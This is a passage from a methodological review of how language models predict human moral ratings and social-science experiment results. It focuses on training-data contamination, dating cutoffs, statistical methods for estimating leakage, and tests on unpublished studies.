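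In *MoCa*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) took 206 stories from 24 published papers and collected new answers from 25 people for each. Of these stories, 144 were about what caused an event and 62 were about whether an act was morally permissible. In one moral story, an explosives expert can save a crowd only by dropping a cinderblock on a teenager who is about to set off a charge by accident, and 72% of people thought dropping it was permissible. The researchers then estimated how much each factor, such as whether the harm was avoidable, shifted people's and models' answers. The models weighted the factors quite differently from people.

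Nie and colleagues sorted the human answers into "yes" (more than 60% said yes), "no" (less than 40%) and "ambiguous". GPT-4 matched the human category on about 42% of the moral stories, the highest of any model tested with a plain prompt. But people's answers were ambiguous on 29 of the 62 stories, so always answering "ambiguous" would have scored 47%. Some of the human categories are also unreliable. If 65% of the population would say yes to a story, the answers from a sample of 25 people will fall in the ambiguous category about 37% of the time.

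A model listed as GPT3.5-davinci-v3 matched only 20% of the categories. This is apparently the same model whose ratings correlated at .95 with people's in the 2023 study. Its training data could easily have included these stories, since all of them came from published papers. The two scores measure different things, but the contrast suggests that the choice of cases matters a lot. Dillion's 464 scenarios ranged from very good to very bad acts, whereas most of these stories are about whether one serious harm is acceptable to prevent another.

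*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* extends this approach to 22 newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4o wrote variations on dilemmas from an existing set, MoralChoice, and the researchers reviewed the variations by hand. In one dilemma, killing a gang's leader is the only way to save a group of hostages. One variation adds that the killing could prevent further crimes, another adds the hostages' terrified screams, and a third replaces the hostages with the reader's family.

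In the human survey, each participant saw one version of each of 20 dilemmas. Mentioning the consequences raised the share who would break the moral rule by 8.3 percentage points on average, emotional detail raised it by 10.5, and a close relationship by 12.2. For most models, mentioning the consequences changed the answers most. However, the confidence intervals for the three human shifts overlap heavily, so their order may be due to chance.

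A model that agreed with people on the original dilemmas didn't necessarily shift its answers as people did when the researchers varied the dilemmas. GPT-4o-mini agreed with people most often on the originals, at 65%. For each variation, the researchers compared the sizes of the human and model shifts across the 20 dilemmas. GPT-4o-mini's rank correlations ranged from .28 to .50. OpenHermes, a small open model, agreed with people on only 35% of the originals, but its correlations were .52 for consequences and .61 for emotional detail.

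These correlations are hard to interpret because the human shifts are imprecise. With 132 participants and four versions, about 33 people answered each version of a dilemma. Chance alone would give the measured shift for a single dilemma a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. The measured shifts for consequences varied by about the same amount across the dilemmas, so nearly all of that variation could be noise. Even a perfect predictor might therefore have a low correlation. Several hundred people per version would give a much better test.

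MoralChoice was public before the training cutoffs of all but one of the models. The researchers considered it safe because they found no sign of widespread discussion or ready-made answers online. The models could still have seen the items, since a single copy of the data could be enough. They are much less likely to have seen the human answers, which came from the new survey. As in the tests by Nie and colleagues, the models gave their own verdicts, so they might have matched people better if asked to predict what people would choose.

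### First reactions and considered judgments

The survey in the context-sensitivity study told participants to follow their first intuition and not to overthink. The researchers suggest that this may explain why people reacted less to consequences, since other research links weighing consequences to slower, more deliberate thought. If so, the same people might respond more like the models after some reflection.

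A quick answer is the right target for a company that wants to know how customers will react to an advertisement. It's less suitable for a hospital committee that wants to know what patients would think of a policy once they understood it, because a model could predict patients' quick answers well and still be wrong about their informed ones.

To test predictions of considered judgments, a researcher would have to record people's first answers, then give them time, the relevant facts and the best arguments on each side. Participants could also discuss the case with people who disagree. They would then answer again and explain their reasons. A third answer a few weeks later would show whether the new judgment lasts. A control group would answer at the same times without the arguments or discussion, since some people change their answers anyway.

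The model would have to predict people's answers both before and after reflection, and beat a baseline that repeats their first answers. Suppose 62% of people approve of a policy at first and 48% approve after reflection. A model that predicts 60% both times is off by only 2 points at first but by 12 points after reflection, when it wrongly predicts that most people still approve.

None of the comparisons between models and people described so far collected judgments this way. Kilov and colleagues came closest by asking people to weigh features and give reasons before reaching a conclusion, but they didn't record a first answer or ask again later. Deliberative polls on public policy already ask a sample of citizens the same questions before and after they study and discuss an issue. A researcher could use the same procedure with unpublished moral scenarios.

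## What a training cutoff can and cannot show

Writing scenarios and recruiting people to judge them takes time and money, so researchers often use recent answers that someone else collected. A model whose training data end in June 2025 can't have been trained on the results of a poll taken that September. Testing a model only on human data first made public after its cutoff therefore avoids contamination, if the dates are right. Many researchers also compare a model's scores on items from before and after the cutoff, and treat a drop as a sign of contamination. This comparison is much less reliable, because scores can fall after the cutoff even when the model has memorized nothing.

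### Dating the human answers

A set of human answers has several dates, and the journal's publication date is often the latest of them.

| What to date | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The item's wording | A preregistration or an older questionnaire may have printed it, which is item exposure |
| Data collection | No text written before people answered can contain their answers |
| The first report of the results | Researchers often post a preprint or data file months before the journal article |
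| Press coverage | A news story may give the finding in words |
| Earlier answers to the same item | A new sample doesn't make an old question new |

The start of data collection is the most useful date to compare with a model's training cutoff. If it falls after the cutoff and nobody had put the item to people before, the training data can't contain the answers. Otherwise, the relevant date is when the results first became public in any form.

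For their biomedical test, Li and colleagues dated each paper by its earliest appearance on a preprint server, on a journal's website or in print. This rule excluded 95 candidate papers that had earlier preprints. They also found that some databases record January 1 when the real date is missing, so a researcher should check such dates by hand.

Studies of human judgment often can't meet this standard. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) compared 15 models with human judgments of ordinary meaning from a 2023 dataset. Fourteen of the 15 could have trained on the data, based on their cutoffs, or their release dates where the cutoff was unknown. The paper identifies the larger models as likely to have done so, and these also matched people best. Their closer match could therefore come from size, exposure to the data, or both.

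*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* used only forum posts from January to March 2025, to reduce overlap with documented training data. This protects the test only for models with earlier cutoffs. Commenters' verdicts appear under the posts, so a later model could easily have trained on both. By the fall of 2026, Li and colleagues were testing a model with a June 2026 cutoff, for which the forum posts would no longer be a clean test.

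### Dating the model

Developers' cutoffs are approximate, and one model can have two different cutoff dates. Anthropic lists February 2025 as the "reliable knowledge cutoff" of Claude Haiku 4.5 and July 2025 as its training data cutoff. The comparison table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives only the February date, defined as the point through which the model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable. A researcher who mistook that date for the end of the training data would count a poll from April 2025 as unseen, although the model may have trained on it. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* also lists February 2025, but only for public web data, and the model's other sources include non-public data from third parties. The safest cutoff to use is the latest documented date plus a margin of at least a month.

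Asking a model for its training cutoff is unreliable. *LLMLagBench* (2025) tested models on dated events to find the date after which their answers got worse. Grok-4 gave its cutoff as November 2023, but its answers stayed accurate for events through late 2024.

A model's knowledge can also end before its documented cutoff. Cheng and colleagues traced such mismatches partly to web crawls whose contents didn't match their dates and partly to problems in removing duplicate text. A test on data from after the documented cutoff is still valid if the model's knowledge ends earlier, but a before-and-after comparison would split the data at the wrong date.

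Developers also update models without renaming them. Neowin's *OpenAI improves STEM answers in updated GPT-4o model and increases emoji use* reports an update that moved GPT-4o's cutoff from November 2023 to June 2024. OpenAI's *Changelog* describes "chat-latest" as a name that points to whichever Instant model ChatGPT currently uses. Researchers should therefore record the exact model version and the date they queried it.

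Web search can make a training cutoff useless by giving the model access to later information. Ma, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *OracleProto*, restricted searches to pages from before a set date and had a second model remove results containing later information. An audit still found leaks in 1.37% of the search results. Telling the model to disregard what it finds is no safer than telling it to ignore its training data. Moral and survey items seldom require research, so it is simpler to turn search off.

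### Failing the check without a leak

*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) attributes a drop in accuracy after the cutoff to contamination, which is the usual interpretation. The models in that study were more accurate on forecasting questions resolved before their cutoffs than on those resolved afterward, by 5 percentage points for GPT-5.4 Mini and up to 26 for Claude Sonnet.

Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, showed that this interpretation can be wrong. They studied forecasts of events, not predictions of moral ratings or survey answers. Their 1,646 yes-or-no questions came from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and all were resolved between mid-2024 and mid-2026. Each question also had a crowd forecast from before the outcome was known. They scored a model by how much its squared error improved on the crowd's:

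s = (c − y)² − (p − y)²,

where p is the model's probability, c is the crowd's, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Subtracting the model's error from the crowd's partly allows for some questions being harder than others.

Researchers tested GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, GPT-5.5 and MiniMax-M3, using only questions resolved at least 30 days after each model's documented cutoff. If those cutoffs were right, none of the outcomes could have been in the training data. The researchers then split each model's questions into an earlier and a later half. Four of the five models did significantly better on the earlier half, by 0.044 to 0.061 points. The gap was only 0.017 for MiniMax-M3, which had the latest cutoff and so the shortest span of questions.

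The likely explanation is recency. Someone who stopped reading the news in June will usually forecast July better than December, and much the same applies to a model after its cutoff. Training data also contain more about recent periods, so the model may know more about the months just before the cutoff than about earlier ones.

To check whether the length of the span mattered, Zhang and Stadie gave all five models the same short span, from March 2026 onward. The gaps shrank to between 0.001 and 0.017, and none was significant. GPT-5.5's gap fell from 0.061 to 0.008. These results also make an understated cutoff a less likely cause of the original gaps. With about 330 questions in each half, the intervals extended roughly 0.05 points either side of zero, so small differences could remain. Some of the original drop may also reflect a change in the kinds of questions that forecasting sites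 asked, but in either case the models had not memorized the outcomes.

Among tests of human judgment, recency probably matters most for polls on current issues. A model trained until June 2025 should predict a July 2025 poll on tariffs more accurately than one taken a year later. People's views on closing an elevator door in a neighbor's face change much more slowly. But older and newer vignettes usually come from different studies, and the newer ones may be harder to predict, which would also lower accuracy after the cutoff.

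### Why scores and dates are not enough

On items from before the cutoff, a model's observed error is

observed error = honest error − leakage.

A model's honest error is the error it would make if it had not read about the outcome. Leakage is the amount by which having read about the outcome reduces that error. For outcomes published after the training cutoff, leakage is zero, so the observed error is the honest error. For outcomes published before the cutoff, the researcher sees only the honest error minus leakage, and cannot work out either number from that difference alone.

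Suppose a model's average squared error is 0.10 before its cutoff and 0.16 after.

| Explanation | Honest error before | Leakage before | Observed error before | Observed error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recency alone | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Leakage alone | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Leakage, on older items that were harder | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.16 |

The data are identical in all three rows. Zhang and Stadie proved the general result that when errors run from 0 to 1, the average leakage could be anything from zero to one minus the observed error. Here the observed error is 0.10, so the upper limit is 0.90. Testing more items makes the estimate of the observed error more precise but doesn't narrow that range. To narrow it, the researcher needs to know something more about what the error before the cutoff would have been without leakage.

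Equal scores before and after the cutoff don't show that a test is free of contamination either. If the error is 0.14 on both sides, the older items may have been harder, and the model's error on them might have been 0.20 if it hadn't seen the answers in training.

Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) showed in *Test of Time* how much the pattern depends on the form of the questions. They had a model write 1,643 multi-step questions based on math and physics papers from a 26-month period. Across eight models, including the one that wrote the questions, accuracy was 2.2 percentage points higher after the cutoff than before it. They then made fill-in-the-blank questions from the abstracts of papers in an earlier benchmark, and three models' accuracy fell by 3.5 to 5.3 points after the cutoff. When they used 400 papers from their own collection instead, accuracy fell by only 0.7 to 2.3 points.

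Having read a paper may not have helped with the multi-step questions, in which case those scores weren't inflated, but the flat scores can't establish this. The same ambiguity would arise if a researcher had a model rewrite old vignettes and then found no drop after the cutoff.

### How much a partial memory helps

A model may retain only a vague idea of a result. Zhang and Stadie represent this as a mixture:

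prediction = (1 − w) × honest prediction + w × truth.

The weight w is 0 if the model remembers nothing useful and 1 if it reproduces the truth exactly. Suppose an event happens, so the truth is 1, and the model would have forecast 0.6 without any memory of the outcome. The squared error of that forecast is (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16. With w = 0.5, the forecast moves halfway to the truth, to 0.8, and the squared error falls to 0.04. A weight of 0.5 therefore removes 75% of the error that a perfect memory would remove.

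The same algebra works for a mean rating. Write h for people's average, m₀ for the model's honest prediction and m for the prediction it makes with some memory of h. Then

m = (1 − w)m₀ + wh,

m − h = (1 − w)(m₀ − h),

(m − h)² = (1 − w)²(m₀ − h)².

Memory therefore removes a fraction 1 − (1 − w)² = w(2 − w) of the squared error, which is already 51% at w = 0.3. Zhang and Stadie didn't apply the formula to ratings, but it also holds when the truth isn't 0 or 1. If the model would rate the elevator sentence −3.28 without memory, it would be 1.2 points from the published −2.08. With w = 0.5, the rating becomes −2.68 and the squared error falls by 75%, from 1.44 to 0.36.

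The 75% applies only to squared error. The absolute error falls from 1.2 to 0.6 points, which is just half. A correlation has no equally simple formula, but it can rise a lot. Suppose a model's honest ratings have the same spread as people's and correlate with them at .80. If w is 0.5 for every item, the correlation becomes

(0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5) / √(0.25 + 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.8) = .95.

This happens to equal the correlation in the 2023 study of 464 scenarios. A model could reach that correlation without remembering the ratings exactly, but the match isn't evidence that the model in that study remembered them.

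The formula also implies that memory helps most where the model's prediction without it would be far off. If a model would have rated an act within 0.1 points of people's average anyway, remembering that average can improve its score only slightly. Surprising findings are therefore the most likely to inflate a score, provided the model has memorized them.

To test the formula, Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of one open model on text that included news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions. The text was the same except that only the informed copy's documents stated the outcomes. The number of documents stating an outcome ranged from 0 to 64 per question. When there were no such documents, the two copies did about equally well. When there were 64, the informed copy's average squared error was 0.063 lower. Across the two highest document counts, the informed copy's gain was larger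 on questions where the uninformed copy had done badly, and the formula's prediction fell within the confidence interval in 7 of 10 groups of questions.

The formula overstated the gain most on the hardest questions, where the model had learned less from its training data. It also assumes that remembering a finding makes the prediction more accurate. A model that had learned a garbled version of a finding from a blog post could do worse than if its training data had never mentioned the study.

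### Looking for a jump at the cutoff

Recency should change a model's honest error gradually, whereas memory of outcomes stops at the cutoff. If error jumps exactly there, the jump can be a measure of leakage near the boundary:

jump = average error just after the cutoff − average error just before it.

The method assumes that, without contamination, the model's error would not jump at the training cutoff. A change in the type of question at that date would violate this assumption, so Zhang and Stadie also looked for jumps at other dates.

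Their clearest results came from programming problems with already documented contamination. The success rates of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, relative to models with later cutoffs, fell by 9.0 and 9.5 percentage points at their own cutoffs and did not fall significantly at the other dates tested. On event forecasts, they found no significant jump for any of four newer models when compared with other companies' models. They could reliably detect only leaks of at least 0.05 to 0.11 points on the squared-error scale, so they could have missed smaller ones.

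GPT-5.5 did show a jump when its answers were compared with forecasts that two related models had submitted before the outcomes were known. Its advantage over those forecasts dropped by 0.078 points at its December 2025 cutoff (95% confidence interval 0.057 to 0.124). This is fairly good evidence of leakage, but only 60 questions came before the cutoff, and jumps as large as 0.048 appeared at dates that were not cutoffs.

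A pollster could apply Zhang and Stadie's method to a large archive of dated surveys, though their own study didn't cover human judgments. Suppose a model's average error falls slowly from 4 to 3 percentage points as poll dates approach its training cutoff, then jumps to 5 points just after it. The gradual fall could come from recency, while the 2-point jump would suggest leakage.

This method works less well for moral vignettes. One paper may contribute 160 sentences with the same publication date, so a jump might only mean that the next paper's sentences are harder. The analysis would have to treat each paper as one data point, and few papers appear each month. Websites and textbooks have also had little time to repeat studies published just before the cutoff, so a model could have learned the older trolley results thoroughly from its training data and still show no jump.

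The size of a jump can also overstate how much a model gained from seeing the answers. In the experiment with two copies, the jump was 0.052 points, about twice the average gain from the planted answers. Most of the planted outcomes were "no", so the informed copy became more inclined to answer "no", which hurt it on later questions. Similarly, a model trained on many harsh moral ratings might become too harsh toward acts it had never seen.

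### Subtracting the change in a clean model

Another method uses a model whose training ended before any of the test items' answers were public. Its scores can still change over time, but memory of those answers can't be the cause. The estimate is

leakage = (error after − error before) for the tested model − (error after − error before) for the clean model.

"Before" and "after" refer to the tested model's cutoff, and the clean model rates the same items. The clean model doesn't have to be as accurate as the tested model. The assumption is that without leakage, both models' errors would have changed by the same amount between the "before" and "after" items.

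Zhang and Stadie applied this to five models, with GPT-5 as the clean model. Before the correction, all five did better on the earlier questions, by 0.006 to 0.060 points. After it, none had a significant gap in the direction that leakage would produce. When they replaced GPT-5 with the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo, the estimate for their main model rose from 0.020 to 0.055. Neither estimate was statistically significant, but the rise illustrates the danger of using a weak model as the clean one. If the weak model predicts recent and distant events equally badly, subtracting its change doesn't remove the effect of recency from the other model's gap.

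They didn't apply this method to moral tests either, but a researcher could do so with vignettes from 2024 and 2026 and a model with a 2025 cutoff. Suppose the model's average error is 0.40 points on the older vignettes and 0.60 on the newer ones, while a clean model from 2023 has errors of 0.70 and 0.75. The error rises by 0.20 points for the tested model and 0.05 for the clean one, so the estimated leakage is the difference, 0.15 points. Adding this to the tested model's error on the older vignettes gives a corrected error of 0.55.

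Researchers published the results for classic dilemmas long before anyone trained a capable language model, so no usable clean model exists for them. People's guesses at the average answers could take the place of a clean model. These guesses can also show whether new scenarios are harder to predict than old ones.

### Asking in several wordings

The last method looks for a statistical trace of partial memory. The researcher asks the model each question in several paraphrases and averages the answers. If the predictions a model makes without remembering the answers are well calibrated, their errors should be unrelated to the predictions themselves. Partial memory changes this because it moves a prediction only part of the way toward the truth, so where it has raised the prediction, the truth tends to be higher still.

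The trace is therefore a positive covariance between the averaged prediction and the remaining error, truth − prediction. If w is the same for every item, the covariance is proportional to w(1 − w). This product is 0.16 for both w = 0.2 and w = 0.8, so a researcher can't infer from the covariance how much the model has memorized. The covariance is zero when the model has memorized the answers perfectly, so the method can't detect the worst case.

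The method also assumes that the researcher can correct the model's calibration using items the model hasn't seen. In the experiment with planted answers, the uncorrected covariance was negative even for the informed copy, because the model was overconfident. After correction and comparison with the uninformed copy, the covariance was positive only where the answers had been planted. On real forecasts, the result depended on the correction method, so Zhang and Stadie treat it as suggestive.

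To try this on moral ratings, a researcher could collect new human answers for some unpublished vignettes and fit a line that corrects the model's tendency to exaggerate, then apply that line to the model's ratings of published vignettes and look for the positive covariance. The researcher would also need to check that people give the paraphrases the same ratings as the originals, and that the correction fits old and new vignettes equally well.

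Zhang and Stadie recommend scoring, where possible, predictions made before the outcomes exist, which needs no correction for leakage. In tests of human judgment, this means recording the model's predictions before the first participant answers.

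## Predicting the results of experiments the model could not have read

Social scientists often wait months or years before publishing an experiment, and some never do, so they have many human answers that no model can have trained on. Researchers usually ask the model to predict a treatment effect, which is the difference in average response between people shown one version of a stimulus and people shown another.

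### From simulated answers to a treatment effect

Suppose 600 people rate their support for a carbon tax from 1 to 7. Half of them first read a sentence saying that the government will return the money to households. Average support is 4.3 in this half and 3.9 in the other, so the effect of the sentence is 0.4 points.

To predict the effect with a language model, a researcher describes an imaginary person, gives the model one version of the text and asks how that person would answer. After repeating this for many imaginary people and both versions, the researcher averages the answers and subtracts:

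predicted effect = m̄₁ − m̄₀

human effect = h̄₁ − h̄₀

Here m̄ is the model's average and h̄ is people's average. The label 1 marks the version with the extra sentence, and 0 marks the version without it.

A model can predict an effect well even when its averages are wrong, because an error that is the same in both conditions cancels out when one average is subtracted from the other. Suppose the true averages are 4.3 and 3.9, an effect of 0.4. A model that predicts 5.6 and 5.0 is more than a point too high on each, but its predicted effect of 0.6 is off by only 0.2. A model that predicts 4.1 for both is off by only 0.2 on each average but misses the effect.

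Different material counts as answer exposure when a model must predict the difference between two groups' average answers in an experiment. An old poll on carbon taxes could make the model's predicted average for each group more accurate without improving its prediction of the difference. But a news story reporting that rebates make carbon taxes more popular reveals the direction of the effect.

### Famous experiments

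This risk is greatest for famous experiments. In Stanley Milgram's obedience studies of the 1960s, an experimenter told participants to give another person what they believed were increasingly strong electric shocks. In the best-known version, about two thirds continued to the highest level. Textbooks, films and magazine articles have retold this result for decades, mostly without quoting the experimenter's script. Searching the training data for the script would therefore miss most of these retellings, and rewording the script would do little to stop a model from using them.

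*Recalibrating the Compass* (2025) reviews six attempts to reproduce experiments with language models, including one by Aher, Arriaga and Kalai in which simulated participants reproduced effects from Milgram's study and three other well-known experiments. *Simulating Public Opinion* notes that Aher, Arriaga and Kalai themselves raised training-data contamination as a problem.

Memory of a famous result can also make a model's prediction worse. Some textbook findings have failed when other researchers repeated the experiment. A model that has learned the original finding would predict it again and be wrong about new participants. But a researcher who scores the model against the original paper would count that prediction as a success.

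### Reproducing published findings

Most large tests have scored models against the results of published experiments. *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas for Replication* (2024) covered 133 findings from 45 studies of media and communication, with more than 19,000 simulated participants run on Claude 3.5. The simulations reproduced the direction and statistical significance of 84 of 111 main effects (76%), which are the overall effects of single factors. They reproduced only 6 of 22 interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on another.

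If the model had recalled each paper's results, it should have done about as well on the interactions as on the main effects, because the same papers reported both. The gap is therefore weak evidence against detailed recall. It doesn't rule out a vaguer memory, since abstracts and news stories usually lead with the main effect. The paper also points out that interactions are harder to replicate with people. If some of the 22 were flukes, a good predictor of human behavior should have failed to reproduce them.

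A model can also fail on results that have been in print for years. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) tested 11 models on nine published laboratory experiments in operations management, which studies decisions such as how much stock to order. The largest Qwen model reproduced seven of the nine results, and the smallest failed on six. Nearly all the models failed on at least one, most often a 2016 experiment on how waiting time affects what people buy. The models had more trouble with experiments in which several people reacted to one another than with those that had a single decision maker.

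In *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, Cui, Li and Zhou (2024) ran 156 experiments from leading social science journals on GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3. The models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects. However, they also produced statistically significant results for up to 83% of the effects where the original human studies had found no significant difference.

Together these figures make a significant simulated result almost worthless as evidence that an effect exists. Suppose 60% of a researcher's hypotheses are true, and simulations come out significant for 81% of the true ones and 83% of the false ones. After a significant simulation, the probability that the hypothesis is true is

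0.6 × 0.81 / (0.6 × 0.81 + 0.4 × 0.83) = 0.59,

slightly lower than before. The real situation may be a little better or worse, because 81% and 83% are the highest rates and may come from different models. Some of the human nulls may also be real effects that the original studies were too small to detect.

One likely cause is that simulated answers vary too little. Suppose two groups of 100 people average 4.0 and 4.1, with a standard deviation of 1.5. The difference is about half its standard error, far from significant. If simulated groups of the same size average 4.0 and 4.2, the model has predicted the difference to within a tenth of a point. But if the simulated answers have a standard deviation of only 0.4, the simulated difference is 3.5 times its standard error and highly significant. The prediction is then a bad miss if scored only on significance, but a good one if scored on the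 size of the effect in scale points.

The 81% should also be compared with a baseline. A program that always predicted a significant effect in the direction the researchers expected would reproduce nearly every published main effect and get every null wrong. GPT-6 Sol showed a weaker form of this bias on biomedical papers published after its cutoff, correctly predicting most of the positive findings but few of the null ones. A model that tends to predict effects can therefore have a high replication rate without any memory of the studies.

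### Seventy survey experiments

The largest test to include unpublished results appeared in *Nature* in July 2026. Ashwini Ashokkumar, Luke Hewitt, Isaias Ghezae and Robb Willer gathered 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans. The original researchers had preregistered all of them, which limits their freedom to pick the analysis with the most striking result. According to *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft*, a report in the German newspaper taz, the team gave GPT-4 each study's design and answer scales, along with profiles of imaginary participants that listed their age, education, ethnicity, gender, party and political outlook. The team averaged GPT-4's simulated answers in each condition and compared the differences between conditions with the real treatment effects.

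They had circulated an earlier version in 2024, and many later papers cite its numbers. The two versions differ in size:

| | 2024 working paper | 2026 article |
|---|---|---|
| Survey experiments | 70 | 70 |
| Treatment effects | 476 | 469 |
| Participants | 105,165 | 119,330 |
| Megastudies | 9 | 15 |
| Effects in the megastudies | 346 | 606 |

In the working paper *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues reported a correlation of .85 between predicted and actual effects. For unpublished studies that could not have been in GPT-4's training data, it was .90. In the 2026 article, the correlation was also strong overall and remained high for studies whose results had not been published or posted by the model's training cutoff. Predictions from prominent open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also correlated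 highly with the actual effects.

The .90 is the most important number, because memory of those studies' results can't explain it. It is higher than the figure for the published studies, but that doesn't show that GPT-4 gained nothing from reading them, because the unpublished effects may have been easier to predict or more widely spread.

Parts of an unpublished study may also have been available to the model. A public preregistration can contain the stimulus and, more usefully for a model, the direction in which the researchers expected the effect to go, which is often correct. A model could therefore benefit from the researchers' expert judgment, although this isn't answer exposure because nobody had answered yet. A careful test would record whether each preregistration was public before the model's training cutoff.

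People also forecast the same effects, a comparison that few studies include, and their pooled forecasts were about as accurate as GPT-4's. The economist Steve Bickley draws attention to a further result, that combining the model's predictions with people's was more accurate than using either alone. This doesn't necessarily mean that the model knew something the forecasters didn't. If two forecasts have errors of equal size σ that correlate at ρ, the error of their average has a variance of

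σ² × (1 + ρ) / 2,

which is smaller than σ² whenever ρ is below 1. The improvement shows only that the model and the people made partly different mistakes.

GPT-4 was much worse at predicting the size of effects. It estimated them at about twice their real size, and taz reports that people's forecasts had the same fault. A study planned around a predicted effect of 0.2 standard deviations needs about 400 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting it. If the real effect is 0.1, a study of that size has only about a 29% chance. Halving all the predictions would correct the average overestimate, but not the errors on individual effects.

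The doubling isn't a sign that GPT-4 memorized particular studies, since models also exaggerate ordinary moral ratings and human forecasters exaggerate effects too. These other exaggerations also weaken the case that the doubling comes from training on published studies, which tend to report large, significant effects because journals favor them.

### Why the megastudies were harder

The team also tested GPT-4 on megastudies, large experiments that compare many interventions at once. The correlations were lower, though still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. Taz describes the megastudies as field experiments, in which researchers observe people in everyday settings, and calls GPT-4's predictions for them considerably less accurate. Predicting what people will do is probably harder than predicting how they will answer a survey.

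A narrower range of effects may be part of the reason as well. If a prediction is the true effect plus an unrelated error, its correlation with the truth is

r = s / √(s² + e²),

where s is the standard deviation of the true effects and e is that of the errors. With e = 0.1, a varied archive with s = 0.2 gives a correlation of .89. A megastudy whose interventions all pursue the same goal might have s = 0.05, and the correlation would then be .45, although the predictions are just as accurate. For someone choosing among 20 messages to encourage vaccination, the lower number is the relevant one, because that choice depends on small differences between similar treatments.

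*Recalibrating the Compass* and *Simulating Public Opinion* both describe an earlier test of GPT-4 on 319 published field experiments, mostly in economics. The model chose the correct conclusion about 78% of the time, but did worse on studies about gender and on those outside Western countries. Since all 319 were published, it could have remembered some of the results. It could have done worse on some studies because it knew less about the populations involved, or because people had written less about those studies.

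Both versions of the study are now public, so the 70 experiments are no longer a safe test for newer models. The sociologist Josef Brüderl, quoted in taz, fears a loop in which findings from simulated data go into the next generation of simulated data. This would contaminate tests of prediction in a new way, because the training text would contain a model's guesses presented as people's answers.

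### Anger at work

A smaller test found equally good predictions for one unpublished experiment. *Can large language models help predict results* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) used a study of how people see men and women who get angry at work. Independent research teams had built 27 versions of the study, including videos, written vignettes and a graphic novel, in which a professional responded to an incident either angrily or not. The 7,665 participants, in 23 countries, rated the professional on competence, warmth, dominance, assertiveness, status and being out of control. The researchers calculated the effect of anger on each of these six ratings separately for male and female professionals and for male and female participants, which gave 24 effects.

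Data collection ended in June 2021, three months before the training cutoff of the two models tested, but nobody had published the results in any form when the models made their predictions in 2023. Lippert and colleagues also checked for leakage by listing five of the six ratings and asking for another, but the model never supplied the sixth. When they asked for recent publications on the topic, the model never named the study. The unpublished status of the results is strong evidence against contamination, and the negative recall tests add only weak evidence.

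The researchers asked the models directly for the 24 effect sizes instead of simulating individual participants. They submitted the same prompt 50 times and averaged the answers.

| Forecaster | Correlation of averaged forecasts with the real effects | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 119 researchers | .87 | 0.02 |
| GPT-4 | .89 | 0.03 |
| GPT-3.5 | .07 | 0.10 |
| University participants, first group | .92 | 0.13 |
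| University participants, second group | .84 | 0.17 |

The last two rows come from a later part of the same project, in which people from a university's participant pool, mostly students, made forecasts before getting any help. The first group's pooled forecasts had a higher correlation than either GPT-4 or the researchers achieved, but the median correlation for individual forecasts in that group was only .49. Ranking the 24 effects roughly correctly was therefore not very hard for a crowd, though the students were much worse at judging the effects' sizes.

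This is probably because the order of the effects depended mostly on which of the six ratings was involved. Lippert and colleagues report that the gender of the professional and of the participant made unexpectedly little difference, so most of the variation was between ratings, for example between the effect of anger on warmth and its effect on dominance. A forecaster who knew that angry people seem less warm and more out of control, and who ignored gender, would have done well. If the 24 effects contain little more information than six would, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-4's .89 runs from about .3 to .99, which is too wide for the difference between .89 and .87 to mean anything.

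The experiment included a good test of whether a forecaster relies too much on the literature. A 2008 study had found that anger raises men's status but lowers women's, and one of the 27 versions repeated it with the original materials. This backlash against women did not reliably appear in the new data, and the researchers who made forecasts had overestimated it. A model that repeated the published finding would have made the same mistake. We can't tell from the overall correlation whether GPT-4 made it, because the gender differences contribute so little to that correlation. A separate score for the difference between angry men and angry women would be more informative.

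Lippert and colleagues also acknowledge that they knew the results when they wrote the prompt. They adapted it from the survey given to the researchers and committed to a single version, which limits the chance that they steered the model toward the answers.

### Attitudes in 34 countries

The main evidence on the other side comes from Lehr, Caliskan and colleagues (2024), in *ChatGPT as Research Scientist*. They first asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to estimate how closely pairs of words are associated in the culture. The answers reproduced the direction of four gender stereotypes that earlier researchers had measured in large collections of text, such as a stronger link between women and the home than between men and the home. This is unsurprising, since the models were trained on text. Their estimates of the stereotypes' strength were less accurate. GPT-4's score for the art and science stereotype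 was 1.46, compared with 0.54 in earlier research.

They then asked the models how attitudes differ among 34 countries. The paper reporting these country-level results, which are based on data from 2.3 million people, first appeared online after the models' training cutoff. It covered explicit attitudes, which people report themselves, and implicit ones, which researchers infer from how quickly people sort words or pictures into categories.

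| Attitude | GPT-4's correlation with explicit attitudes | GPT-4's correlation with implicit attitudes |
|---|---|---|
| Sexuality | .71 | .15 |
| Age | −.40 | −.12 |
| Gender, science and liberal arts | −.19 | −.07 |

These are differences between countries rather than treatment effects. Each correlation is also imprecise because it is based on only 34 countries. The interval around .15 runs from about −.2 to .5.

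GPT-4 hardly distinguished between implicit and explicit sexuality attitudes. Its predictions of the two correlated at .95, about as closely as repeated predictions of the same attitude did. In the real data, the two are generally not strongly related. Lehr and colleagues suggest that the model fell back on training data about sexuality attitudes in general. Their Google Scholar search for "sexuality attitudes" returned 2,710 results, while "implicit sexuality attitudes" returned 26.

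Their summary, that neither model could predict new results, is too negative about the .71, which is a fairly good prediction of data posted after the cutoff. Still, it is hard to call this a prediction of something unseen, because pollsters had been asking people in many countries about homosexuality for years. A model that had read those polls could rank the countries without having seen the new dataset.

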